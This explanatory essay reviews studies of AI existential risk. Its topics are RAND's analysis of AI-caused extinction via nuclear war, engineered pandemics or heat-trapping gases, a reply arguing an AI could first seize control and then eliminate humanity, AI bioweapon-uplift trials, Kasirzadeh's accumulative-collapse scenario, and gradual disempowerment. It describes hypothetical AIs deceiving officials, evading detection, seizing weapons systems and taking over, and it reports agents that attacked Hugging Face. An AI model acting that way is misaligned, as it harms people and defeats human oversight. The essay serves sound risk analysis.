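Nuclear weapons turned out to be the least likely of the three means to cause extinction. Nine countries together have just over 12,000 warheads. To kill 8.2 billion people directly, each warhead would have to kill about 680,000, with no overlap. That is impossible because so many people live in villages and on farms. Fallout and nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks the sunlight that crops need, would kill many more. But Vermeer writes that even an attack on the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

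The team considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, or AI might deceive officials into ordering a strike or gain unauthorised control of the systems involved. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". Any of the three could still start a war that killed a large part of humanity.

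Vermeer's article makes a stronger claim about pandemics than the report does. He writes that the team considered them a plausible extinction threat, because diseases could probably be engineered to kill nearly everyone who caught them and AI could help spread them around the world. According to The Sociable, the team could not determine in the report whether this was a likely extinction risk, but "cannot rule out the possibility". The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, so an AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way.

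The report did not count ordinary climate change as an extinction threat because people could move, as far as the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic people make in a year, would leave humans nowhere to live. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of the hypothesis.

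The gases would overcome the main obstacle in the pandemic scenario because they would heat isolated islands along with everywhere else. But someone would have to produce them on an industrial scale and hide both the production and its effects from international monitoring. The team found it unclear what AI would contribute. Their best candidate for causing extinction is therefore the one that has least to do with AI, and people with enough factories and secrecy might in principle attempt it without AI.

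An attacker might also combine several methods. The team thought the risk of extinction could stay high even if enough people survived to continue the species, because a small population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

### From mass death to extinction

Suppose a disease infects everyone and kills 99.99% of the world's 8.2 billion people. About 820,000 survive. Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, the disease would need a death rate of at least

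1 − 5,000 / 8,200,000,000 = 0.9999994

or about 99.99994%. The two percentages look almost the same, but one person in 10,000 survives the first disease and one in 1.64 million survives the second. The exact minimum makes little difference. If the species needed 50,000 survivors to recover, the disease would still have to kill about 99.9994%.

A technology that could kill billions of people may still be far from able to kill everyone. If a disaster killed nine people in ten, then kept striking with the same effect on whoever remained, the first strike would kill 7.4 billion people and leave 820 million. The fourth would leave 820,000, and only the seventh would bring the number below 5,000. Each later strike would have to be just as deadly as the first, against people who are fewer, further apart and aware of what is coming.

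These calculations assume that the disease reaches everyone. Even a disease that killed everyone it infected would leave 8.2 million survivors if it missed one person in a thousand.

The survivors' location also matters. A disease that spared one person in 10,000 at random would leave about 100 people in a city of a million and probably nobody in a village of 500. Many survivors might never find one another. An island that kept the disease out would still have its families, tools and skills. A few thousand people who stayed together might have a better chance of continuing the species than a larger number scattered across continents, although rebuilding a civilisation would be much harder.

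### What an AI would need

The RAND team identified four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction by any of the three means:

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough.
4. The ability to survive and operate without people to maintain it.

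They concluded that an attempt would fail if any of these was missing. Vermeer adds that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The fourth is probably the furthest from what AI systems can do now. They run on electricity and computer chips that people supply and maintain, and a pandemic would kill those people long before the AI had reached the last isolated community. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 stopped when their runs on OpenAI's computers ended, even though the whole human economy was still working. Capable general-purpose robots would considerably weaken the protection that this dependence gives humanity.

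The first requirement is more debatable, because an AI might kill everyone out of indifference, as Carlsmith and Soares suggest. Vermeer replies, in effect, that his team's scenarios are all so hard to carry out that none could happen by accident. This is convincing for an AI that has to work in secret against people who would stop it, but less so for one that already ran most of the world's industry, because it might make the planet uninhabitable while pursuing something else.

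Vermeer does not think the possibility of extinction justifies halting AI development, because people greatly value the benefits they expect from it. The study supports that advice only partly, because whether the benefits outweigh the danger depends on how probable the danger is, which his team chose not to estimate. He also recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent gases, improving surveillance for pandemics, and researching AI safety. These recommendations are easier to accept because they would also reduce the danger from human attackers.

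### The reply from the Existential Risk Observatory

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about such dangers, replied in June 2025 that RAND had misunderstood how an AI would cause extinction. It argued that those who take over a country seldom kill all its inhabitants. Its example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The Netherlands surrendered after the bombing killed about 1,150 of its 9 million people, or about one in 8,000. On this view, an AI would first gain control by showing that resistance was hopeless, or by manipulating and hiring people. It could then cause extinction at whatever pace and by whatever means it chose.

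Over centuries, such a regime could end humanity without a weapon that killed 99.99994% of people. If each generation were half the size of the one before, the population would fall below 5,000 after 21 generations, or roughly 500 years, and reach zero after about 33. Isolated communities would offer little protection, because an AI that controlled the whole world could look for them one at a time. It could also have people build the robots that would eventually replace them, which would satisfy RAND's fourth requirement.

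But the reply assumes that the AI already controls people who would otherwise resist, and RAND's imagined AI lacks that control. RAND's findings still apply to an AI that tries to kill everyone while governments, armies and engineers are free to act against it. They don't apply to an AI that has already defeated all of these, and Vermeer's general claim that extinction would be very hard to bring about is too broad if meant to include that case.

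The example of Rotterdam suggests that control can be gained with little effort, but it doesn't show that control will last. The Dutch surrendered within days, yet the occupation ended after five years, with the help of allies whom Germany had not conquered. If an AI ruled the whole world, there would be no outside allies to help end its rule, so the example doesn't settle whether that rule would be permanent.

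The Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three known means. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to reassure people about a system more intelligent than they are. But the possibility of an unknown method is only a reason for uncertainty, and someone who thinks extinction is likely still has to explain how the last few thousand people would die.

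### People who use AI to make biological weapons

Experts also worry about people using AI as a weapon, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Biological weapons are the most discussed example. Such an attacker could cause a disaster without any of the last three abilities on RAND's list. A disease that killed 10 million people would reach ten times the Delphi study's threshold for catastrophe but kill only about 0.12% of humanity.

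Such attacks have been very rare. David Manheim, who founded a research organisation concerned with humanity's long-term survival, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have the expertise and resources that a biological weapon requires. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that AI will supply the expertise. He expects that if many people had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it.

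Nobody has publicly documented an attack of this kind. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (October 2026) also reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself or made a dangerous pathogen without supervision. Researchers have instead measured how much AI helps people with related work, which they call uplift.

AI can make a large difference on written tests. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices who had only the internet. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. These tests don't measure the physical work that making a pathogen would also require.

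### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the physical work directly. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The filters that normally block dangerous biology questions were switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without guidance on five tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus. The judges did not know who had used AI.

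The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial found no sign that AI helped novices complete all three tasks.

With so few successes, the result is weak evidence in either direction. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed which group did better. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the control group's. The 95% interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance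 of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. It also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. From the pooled data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how low the success rates were, so it deserves less weight than the one they had planned.

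Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model. This fits a common view that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by watching and doing and can't easily get from text. But Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would also often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and RAND later examined the participants' conversations with the models and found the same thing, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* (November 2026). A shortage of practical skill might protect the world for a long time, but developers are working hard to make their models' answers more accurate, which makes the trial less reassuring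 about the future.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that tacit knowledge was never much of a barrier. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb that required complex chemistry. They also report that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus, and they conclude that existing models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. The trial suggests, however, that novices struggle to follow even accurate guidance. But its participants had only eight weeks and no reason to be obsessed with the task, whereas a determined attacker might persist for years.

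The trial can't settle how dangerous AI is today, partly because the models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The participants were novices, and the review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. The trial could also overstate the danger, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

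More recent evidence is limited. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial by the AI developer Reflection. It compared how much Reflection's new model, Beam, and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection acknowledges that the study was not statistically significant and covered only one pathogen. Comparing a new model with one already available can also miss a gradual increase in risk, because each release could be only slightly more helpful than the one before while the total help available kept growing. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

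The risk depends on how many people attempt an attack as well as on uplift, so even a precise measure of uplift would not be enough to estimate it. In an invented example, 100 people a year attempt an attack, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one success in a year is about 1%. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to about 1.4%. If AI also persuaded ten times as many people to try, it would rise to about 13%. The laboratory trial did not measure whether AI leads more people to try.

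A successful attack could be among the worst disasters in history without threatening the survival of the species. Communities would isolate themselves, and human attackers would be no better able to reach them than RAND's imagined AI. The remaining danger is that the attack would weaken humanity just before some other disaster.

### The five questions

The answers are very different for an AI that caused extinction and for people who used AI to carry out a biological attack.

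| Question | Extinction caused by AI | Biological attack by people using AI |
|---|---|---|
| How many die? | Everyone | Possibly millions |
| How far does the harm reach? | Every inhabited place, including communities that isolate themselves | Possibly most countries, if the disease is contagious |
| How long does it last? | Forever | Probably months or years, depending on how quickly people contain the disease |
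| Can the survivors recover? | There are none | Very probably, unless another disaster follows |
| Who holds control afterwards? | The AI, for as long as it can keep itself running | People |

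## Many smaller AI harms that add up to a collapse

A takeover or a deliberate attempt to kill everyone would need at least one extremely capable AI system. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that civilisation could also collapse without one. In her view, many smaller harms from ordinary AI systems could weaken society over the years until one more shock brought it down for good. She illustrates this with a 2040 scenario she calls "the perfect storm MISTER".

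Kasirzadeh's argument connects two groups of researchers who usually work apart. One studies harms such as deepfakes, discrimination, surveillance and job losses, and the other studies threats to humanity's survival. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, said in 2023 that the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious" in the way his were. Kasirzadeh accepts that most such harms are not existential by themselves, but thinks some could become so in combination.

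### The decisive and accumulative hypotheses

Kasirzadeh calls the more familiar view the decisive hypothesis. On this view, the existential risk from a superintelligence is that of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's potential. Her main example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It kills people because they might switch it off and because it can turn their bodies into more paperclips.

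Her own accumulative hypothesis is that existential risks build up from a series of smaller disruptions. These gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, until a triggering event causes irreversible collapse. She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor.

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | One superintelligence | Many AI systems that each cause local disruption |
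| How it spreads | Into every part of society, because the superintelligence can reach them all | Through particular groups of connected systems |
| How it develops | Quickly and in one direction | Gradually, with partial recoveries along the way |
| Kasirzadeh's proposed response | Central control of advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation | Separate bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find |

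In *The Precipice*, by contrast, Ord reserves the word "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event" and doesn't apply it to several events whose harm adds up. He sees an existential catastrophe as the moment when humanity failed. The disagreement is partly about words, because Ord is defining a catastrophe while Kasirzadeh is describing what might cause one. Her hypothesis also ends with a triggering event, so Ord could call that event the catastrophe and the earlier harms its causes. But the definition can affect what people try to prevent, since someone who looks only for a single enormous event may ignore the years beforehand, when prevention would probably be easiest.

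Other researchers have since taken up the idea. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists mass unemployment, the concentration of power and the erosion of shared knowledge among its accumulative risks. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that declining shared prosperity and impaired learning could polarise and eventually destabilise societies. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies similar reasoning to one person's conversations with a chatbot. Each reply might be sympathetic and break no rules, but a long series of them could still influence the person in harmful ways. The paper presents this scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that it happens in every system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) also cites Kasirzadeh, but it is mainly about institutions that keep working while they stop serving people.

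### The perfect storm

In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, AI assistants help people with most decisions, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data over the internet. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

| Harm | What has happened by 2040 | How it could weaken the rest of society |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible | Voters can't agree on what has gone wrong, so they don't demand repairs |
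| Insecurity | Criminals break into household devices, networks of hijacked devices attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier diseases | Stolen personal data makes propaganda more convincing, and the attacks give governments a reason for more surveillance |
| Surveillance and loss of trust | Democracies have adopted methods once associated with authoritarian states | People ignore official warnings and cooperate less in emergencies |
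| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth | Unemployed and angry people are easier to turn against one another, and governments have less money for repairs |
| Rights infringement | AI systems collect private data constantly and single people out unfairly | Journalists and critics who might expose the other problems keep quiet |

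Kasirzadeh describes some of the links in the last column, and the others follow fairly directly from her scenario. Some of the harms also make themselves worse. Once propaganda has fooled someone, that person is easier to fool again. When a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. In the scenario, the economy has also split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, with separate technologies and currencies, so the countries that most need to cooperate have fewer ways to do so.

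Several parts of the scenario have real precedents. Kasirzadeh cites the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against civil society groups in Poland. She also cites pharmaceutical company researchers who showed that drug-discovery AI could help design toxic chemicals similar to the nerve agent VX. These cases make the individual harms more believable, but they are not evidence that the harms would combine as she describes. The scenario's figures for jobs and wealth are assumptions, not forecasts.

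The collapse begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and financial markets, which AI had already made unstable, crash. Riots follow. Years of deepfakes and disinformation have left people so distrustful that attempts to restore order fail, and AI systems in hospitals and communications networks make more mistakes because conditions have changed so much. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

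This trigger weakens the scenario as an illustration of the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could cause a collapse once society is fragile. But a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be among the worst disasters of modern times even in a healthy society. To judge how much the earlier harms matter, we would need to compare the effects of the same attack on a world with the MISTER harms and a world without them. If both collapsed, the attack would be the real danger and the case would be closer to a decisive one. The collapse would have depended on the accumulated harms if it happened only in the world that had them.

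### How a small disturbance could become a collapse

Kasirzadeh explains the process with systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complicated whole affect one another. She focuses on the economic, political and military systems. The mechanism has four steps:

1. **Disturbance.** Something goes wrong in one place. For example, a bank's AI model contains an error and underestimates the risk of certain loans.
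2. **Spread.** The disturbance reaches other systems through their connections. Other banks have bought the same model or rely on its results.
3. **Amplification.** Each failure makes the next one larger. The banks sell the loans at the same time, prices fall, and automated trading systems respond to the fall by selling more.
4. **Threshold.** The system changes from one state to another. Banks stop lending, healthy companies can't pay their workers, and calm markets no longer return by themselves.

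The last step distinguishes a collapse from a long run of bad luck. Kasirzadeh compares it to glass that withstands increasing pressure until it suddenly shatters. After such a change, removing the original cause may not undo the damage. For example, correcting the error in the bank's model would not reopen companies that had already gone bankrupt.

Amplification can take two forms. In an error cascade, one AI system passes a mistake to others that build on it, as when a news summary invents a fact and other programs repeat it. In a feedback loop, an effect worsens the problem that caused it, as when surveillance provokes resistance and the resistance leads to more surveillance.

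Some feedback loops limit harm. If food becomes scarce, its price rises and farmers plant more. If a company's AI system makes expensive mistakes, the company has a reason to replace it. The accumulative hypothesis holds only if harmful loops overpower these corrections in several parts of society during the same period. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how the different kinds of loop interact or which early signs would show that a threshold was near.

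### A toy model of damage and repair

A toy model with invented numbers can show what the argument depends on. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100. Each year, shocks reduce it by 8 points and repair restores 5, for a net loss of 3. Resilience is 52 after sixteen years and 49 after seventeen. If essential services begin to bring one another down once resilience is below 50, the collapse begins in the seventeenth year.

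If repair restores 8 points a year instead, resilience never falls. The shocks are just as frequent and severe, but their damage doesn't accumulate. A long list of AI harms is therefore not enough to support the hypothesis, which also requires damage to exceed repair for many years.

Repair might also weaken over time, because the harms affect the people and institutions that do the repairing. In the last column below, repair starts at 8 points a year and declines by half a point each year.

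| Resilience after | Repair restores 5 | Repair restores 8 | Repair starts at 8 and declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 70 | 100 | 77.5 |
| 13 years | 61 | 100 | 61 |
| 15 years | 55 | 100 | 47.5 |
| 17 years | 49 | 100 | 32 |

The society with declining repair looks healthier after ten years than the one with a constant shortfall, but it crosses the threshold two years sooner. Of the three, it is the closest to Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which distrust, censorship and inequality make the other problems harder to correct. If a real collapse developed this way, people would have little warning in the early years.

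The model also shows why a moderate shock could trigger a collapse. A society at 100 could easily withstand a sudden loss of 25 points, but the same loss would take a society that had already declined to 70 down to 45.

Real societies usually put more effort into repair as damage becomes more obvious. Suppose people repair a fifth of the missing resilience every year. Resilience then falls towards 60 and levels off, because a fifth of the missing 40 points is 8, which equals the yearly damage. This society would never collapse from the yearly damage alone, but it would have only 10 points left to absorb a sudden shock.

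Nobody has measured these quantities for a real society. Kasirzadeh offers no numerical model or probability, and she recommends computer simulations as the next step. She sees no inherent reason to think her hypothesis is less plausible than the decisive one. That is a fair argument for studying both, but it doesn't show that either is likely.

She also considers the objection that the process is too complex for anyone to predict. She answers that the world really is this complex, and that monitoring could reveal when harms were approaching a dangerous level. Monitoring would be useful, but someone has to specify in advance what level is dangerous. Until then, ten years without a collapse would be consistent with the hypothesis being either true or false.

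### Why the same shock can do more or less damage

Disaster researchers have a way to separate a shock from the weakness of the society it hits. An earthquake in an empty desert harms nobody, and one in a city of well-designed buildings may do little damage. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply this idea to threats to humanity. They presented the work in 2016 at the first conference of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the approach has since become common among researchers in the field. They write it as a formula:

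existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes the hazard more likely to harm people, such as badly designed buildings. Exposure is how much the hazard and the weakness overlap, such as how many of those buildings are in an earthquake zone.

Suppose a region's power grid has a 10% chance each year of a serious cyberattack, an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding, and 80% of the region's hospitals have no generator. On average, 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80, or 4%, of the hospitals would lose power each year. Giving generators to half of the unprotected hospitals would reduce this to 2%, and so would preventing half of the attacks. The three factors are not independent in practice, because attackers look for weak targets, so the formula is more useful as a checklist than as a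 calculation.

Liu and colleagues classify vulnerabilities partly by how people are responsible for them. Some, such as the lack of effective global institutions for managing crises, exist because nobody acted. Others result from carelessness. Companies and governments have built centralised power grids and put the same computer chips, with the same security flaws, into machines worldwide. People also keep some vulnerabilities deliberately, as when an intelligence service discovers a flaw in important software and hides it for use against a rival. The rest, such as the need for regular food and water, come from being human.

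Slow and tangled routes to disaster have been called "boring apocalypses". Even if AI-driven unemployment, cyberattacks and propaganda never cause a catastrophe directly, they could damage international cooperation so badly that governments fail to deal with a different danger, such as an engineered disease. This possibility seems easier to defend than the full MISTER scenario, because AI would only have to weaken humanity's defences, not bring down civilisation by itself.

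Connections between societies can also help them recover. Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Era of Global Risk* that a disaster in one region will now cascade around the world through travel, the internet and supply chains. But Martin Rees, the astronomer who wrote the preface, observes that phones and the internet helped people cope with the COVID-19 shutdowns, and praises the worldwide effort to develop vaccines. How fragile societies are therefore depends on what the connections carry and whether people can still use them after a shock.

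### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows to detect intruders, and many of the computers crashed again whenever someone restarted them. AI did not cause the accident, but it is a useful test of fragility because one fault hit organisations all over the world at once.

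The 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services. Parametrix, which insures businesses against computer outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. That is about a twentieth of the Delphi study's $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe, although the worldwide cost was presumably higher.

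CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, too late for the computers that had already crashed. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time, but CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows installations were running again by July 25, six days after the failure. Delta Air Lines had more trouble than its competitors, partly because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

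The outage went through the first three steps of Kasirzadeh's mechanism. A disturbance in one company spread through a shared product, and at Delta a computer failure grew into a much longer failure to get crews to their planes. But society never approached the fourth step. Repairs proceeded faster than damage accumulated, and CrowdStrike promised to release similar updates in stages so that a future mistake would reach fewer computers at first. The toy model leaves out this kind of learning, which can make a society more resilient than it was before the shock.

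This was an easy test in several respects. The electricity stayed on, and technicians could talk to one another. CrowdStrike knew what it had done wrong and wanted to help, whereas the attackers in Kasirzadeh's scenario would presumably try to undo any repairs. The quick recovery is good evidence that a single widespread failure won't easily bring down a modern society, but much weaker evidence about a deliberate attack that cuts off electricity and communications for months.

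### Would a collapse be permanent?

According to Roman's *Theories and Models*, the archaeologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established level of social and political complexity. This definition requires neither mass death nor a lasting loss, so many collapses would be ordinary catastrophes.

Past societies have recovered from enormous losses. The Black Death killed between a quarter and half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, and perhaps a tenth of the world's population. Europe's population took about two centuries to recover, but the plague did little lasting harm to the continent's economic and technological development. After the atomic bomb destroyed most of Hiroshima in 1945, trains and water pumps were running again within days, and the city regained its earlier population within about a decade.

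Recovery can also be very slow. The city of Rome had about a million inhabitants at its ancient peak and did not exceed that number again until the 1930s. By the year 1000, people elsewhere had preserved or rediscovered much of what the Romans knew, and some had gone well beyond it, though someone living in Rome then might reasonably have thought the loss was permanent.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past collapses did not cause human extinction and were recoverable. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, and cites COVID-19 as an example of how quickly a local crisis can become global. This is a good reason to think that a modern collapse would reach further than earlier ones, but not sufficient reason to think it would be permanent. COVID-19 spread almost everywhere, yet the world recovered from most of the disruption within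 a few years.

The historical record, made up entirely of recoveries, is also somewhat less reassuring than it looks. The Black Death left most people alive, and Hiroshima had help rebuilding from the rest of Japan and later the rest of the world. No industrial civilisation has ever collapsed everywhere at once. And we couldn't have observed a permanent collapse of all humanity, because we wouldn't now have an advanced civilisation in which to study it.

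Few people have studied recovery from a global collapse in detail. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that no university has a department for the subject, and governments have little incentive to plan for a world in which their countries may no longer exist. Rodriguez investigated whether a collapse of civilisation would lead fairly directly to human extinction, and thinks it unlikely. She calls her work a first step, and does not estimate how likely a collapse is, or how likely one would be to cause indefinite technological stagnation or a lasting dystopia. Her conclusion makes extinction seem less likely after a MISTER collapse, but leaves open whether the survivors would regain an advanced civilisation.

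Haydn Belfield addresses that question in a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*, a book about societies that fell apart or narrowly survived. He thinks that extinction and an unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely, although neither can be ruled out. He considers the ethical and political systems that would dominate the world after it recovered more important, because a rebuilt world might have all of today's technology but much worse governments.

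If 99% of humanity died, about 80 million people would remain, roughly as many as were alive in 2500 BC. They would have advantages over people in earlier ages, including libraries, machines they could repair or copy, and probably some surviving engineers, doctors and farmers. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, most buildings and factories would also survive the initial blackout, although the wars that follow could destroy them.

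There are also reasons why recovery might be harder than it was in the past:

- Earlier societies could get help or knowledge from outside. After a global collapse, there might be no unaffected country to provide either.
- People have already used much of the coal that is easy to reach. The philosopher William MacAskill worries that this could make it harder to build an industrial economy a second time.
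- Most people in rich countries don't know how to grow their own food, and much of what humanity knows is on computers that need electricity and spare parts.
- A second disaster, such as a war or a disease, could strike while the population was still small and scattered.

None of these difficulties clearly makes recovery impossible. Survivors short of coal could burn wood or build simple water turbines, so the shortage might slow industry without preventing it. Even slow progress can be enough, for the same reason that a takeover would be hard to make permanent. If survivors had a steady 10% chance of rebuilding in each century, the chance that they would still not have rebuilt after 5,000 years would be only about 0.5%.

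A collapse of this kind would also stop most of the AI systems that helped cause it, if the blackout lasted. Deepfakes, mass surveillance and automated trading all need electricity, working computers and a functioning internet. Distrust, poverty and war could outlast these systems, but AI would no longer be adding to the damage. A MISTER collapse differs in this way from a takeover, in which an AI system would be working to prevent recovery.

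### What would make the collapse existential

Greaves counts a war or pandemic as existential if it reduces humanity to a much smaller population living at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never re-emerges. A MISTER collapse could meet the same standard if something kept the survivors and their descendants from ever rebuilding, regardless of how many harms led up to it. They might lack an irreplaceable resource, or suffer repeated disasters until too few people were left.

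It seems at least as plausible that politics could make the damage permanent. Frightened people might accept a dictatorship that promised to restore electricity and order, and it could inherit the surveillance systems already in place in 2040. If it gained control of the whole world and nobody could ever remove it, the outcome would be existential even though the electricity had been restored. Anyone proposing this scenario would still need to explain how one government could unite a world that had just broken apart and then keep power indefinitely.

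Kasirzadeh doesn't show that either would happen. She writes that recovery would be extremely challenging and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility. She therefore makes a better case for a global catastrophe than for an existential one. Backup power, more varied software and trustworthy public institutions would help against many other disasters too, so governments don't need to know whether a collapse would be permanent before investing in them.

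### The five questions

1. **How many die?** Kasirzadeh gives no number. Long blackouts, hunger and war could kill millions or even billions of people, but nothing in the scenario would kill everyone.
2. **How far does the harm reach?** Almost everywhere, though not equally. Places that depend heavily on electricity and imported food would suffer most at first.
3. **How long does it last?** The harms build up for years before the attack. The collapse could then last for years or centuries, depending on how much the wars destroyed.
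4. **Can the survivors recover?** Probably, judging by history and the little research there is. The collapse would be existential only if something permanently prevented it.
5. **Who holds control afterwards?** People do, although they may be divided among weak governments and armed groups. No AI system takes over, but a human dictatorship might.

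## Losing control of institutions without a disaster

Institutions can fail the people they exist for without collapsing. A government might go on collecting taxes, policing the streets and holding elections even though its citizens' wishes no longer affected what it did. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argue that AI could gradually bring economies, states and cultures to this condition, and that humanity might never be able to reverse it. Unlike in the MISTER scenario, electricity and hospitals would keep working. They presented the argument later that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning, in *Position* (2025).

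### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues call an institution aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep institutions aligned partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they depend on them. A company pays its workers because it can't produce anything without them, and a government builds schools partly because educated people pay more tax.

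Kulveit and his co-authors think this need may matter more than votes, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people. One of them argues more briefly in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that civilisation serves human interests mostly because humans are useful to it, so it will probably serve them less once human thinking stops being useful.

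An institution that no longer needs people won't necessarily harm them. The argument therefore also depends on the claims that institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, such as addictive products, and that AI systems would pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Most people earn money by working and spend it on things they want, so the economy mostly produces things people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complicated tasks, which AI might eventually do too.

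Companies would have strong reasons to replace human workers with AI. A human expert takes years to train, but a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computers. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, and have few equivalent costs for AI. The expectation of automation could speed it up, because students avoid professions they expect AI to take over and companies stop training people for them.

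Wages might give little warning. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks.

The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, until they have almost no say in what it is for. Suppose people direct 99% of all spending and AI systems direct 1%. If spending by people grows 2% a year and spending by AI systems grows 20%, then after 50 years people will spend about 2.7 times as much as before, but less than 3% of the total.

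In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford what they need. This could happen in a booming economy if AI-run firms competed with people for land and energy. If incomes doubled while the prices of land and energy rose fourfold, people could buy only half as much land or energy as before.

### States

Rulers have always needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given ordinary people some power over them. Kulveit and his co-authors say investment in education, which a competitive economy required, was a substantial reason South Korea and Taiwan became democracies two generations later. Even a totalitarian state needs human police, who can refuse orders.

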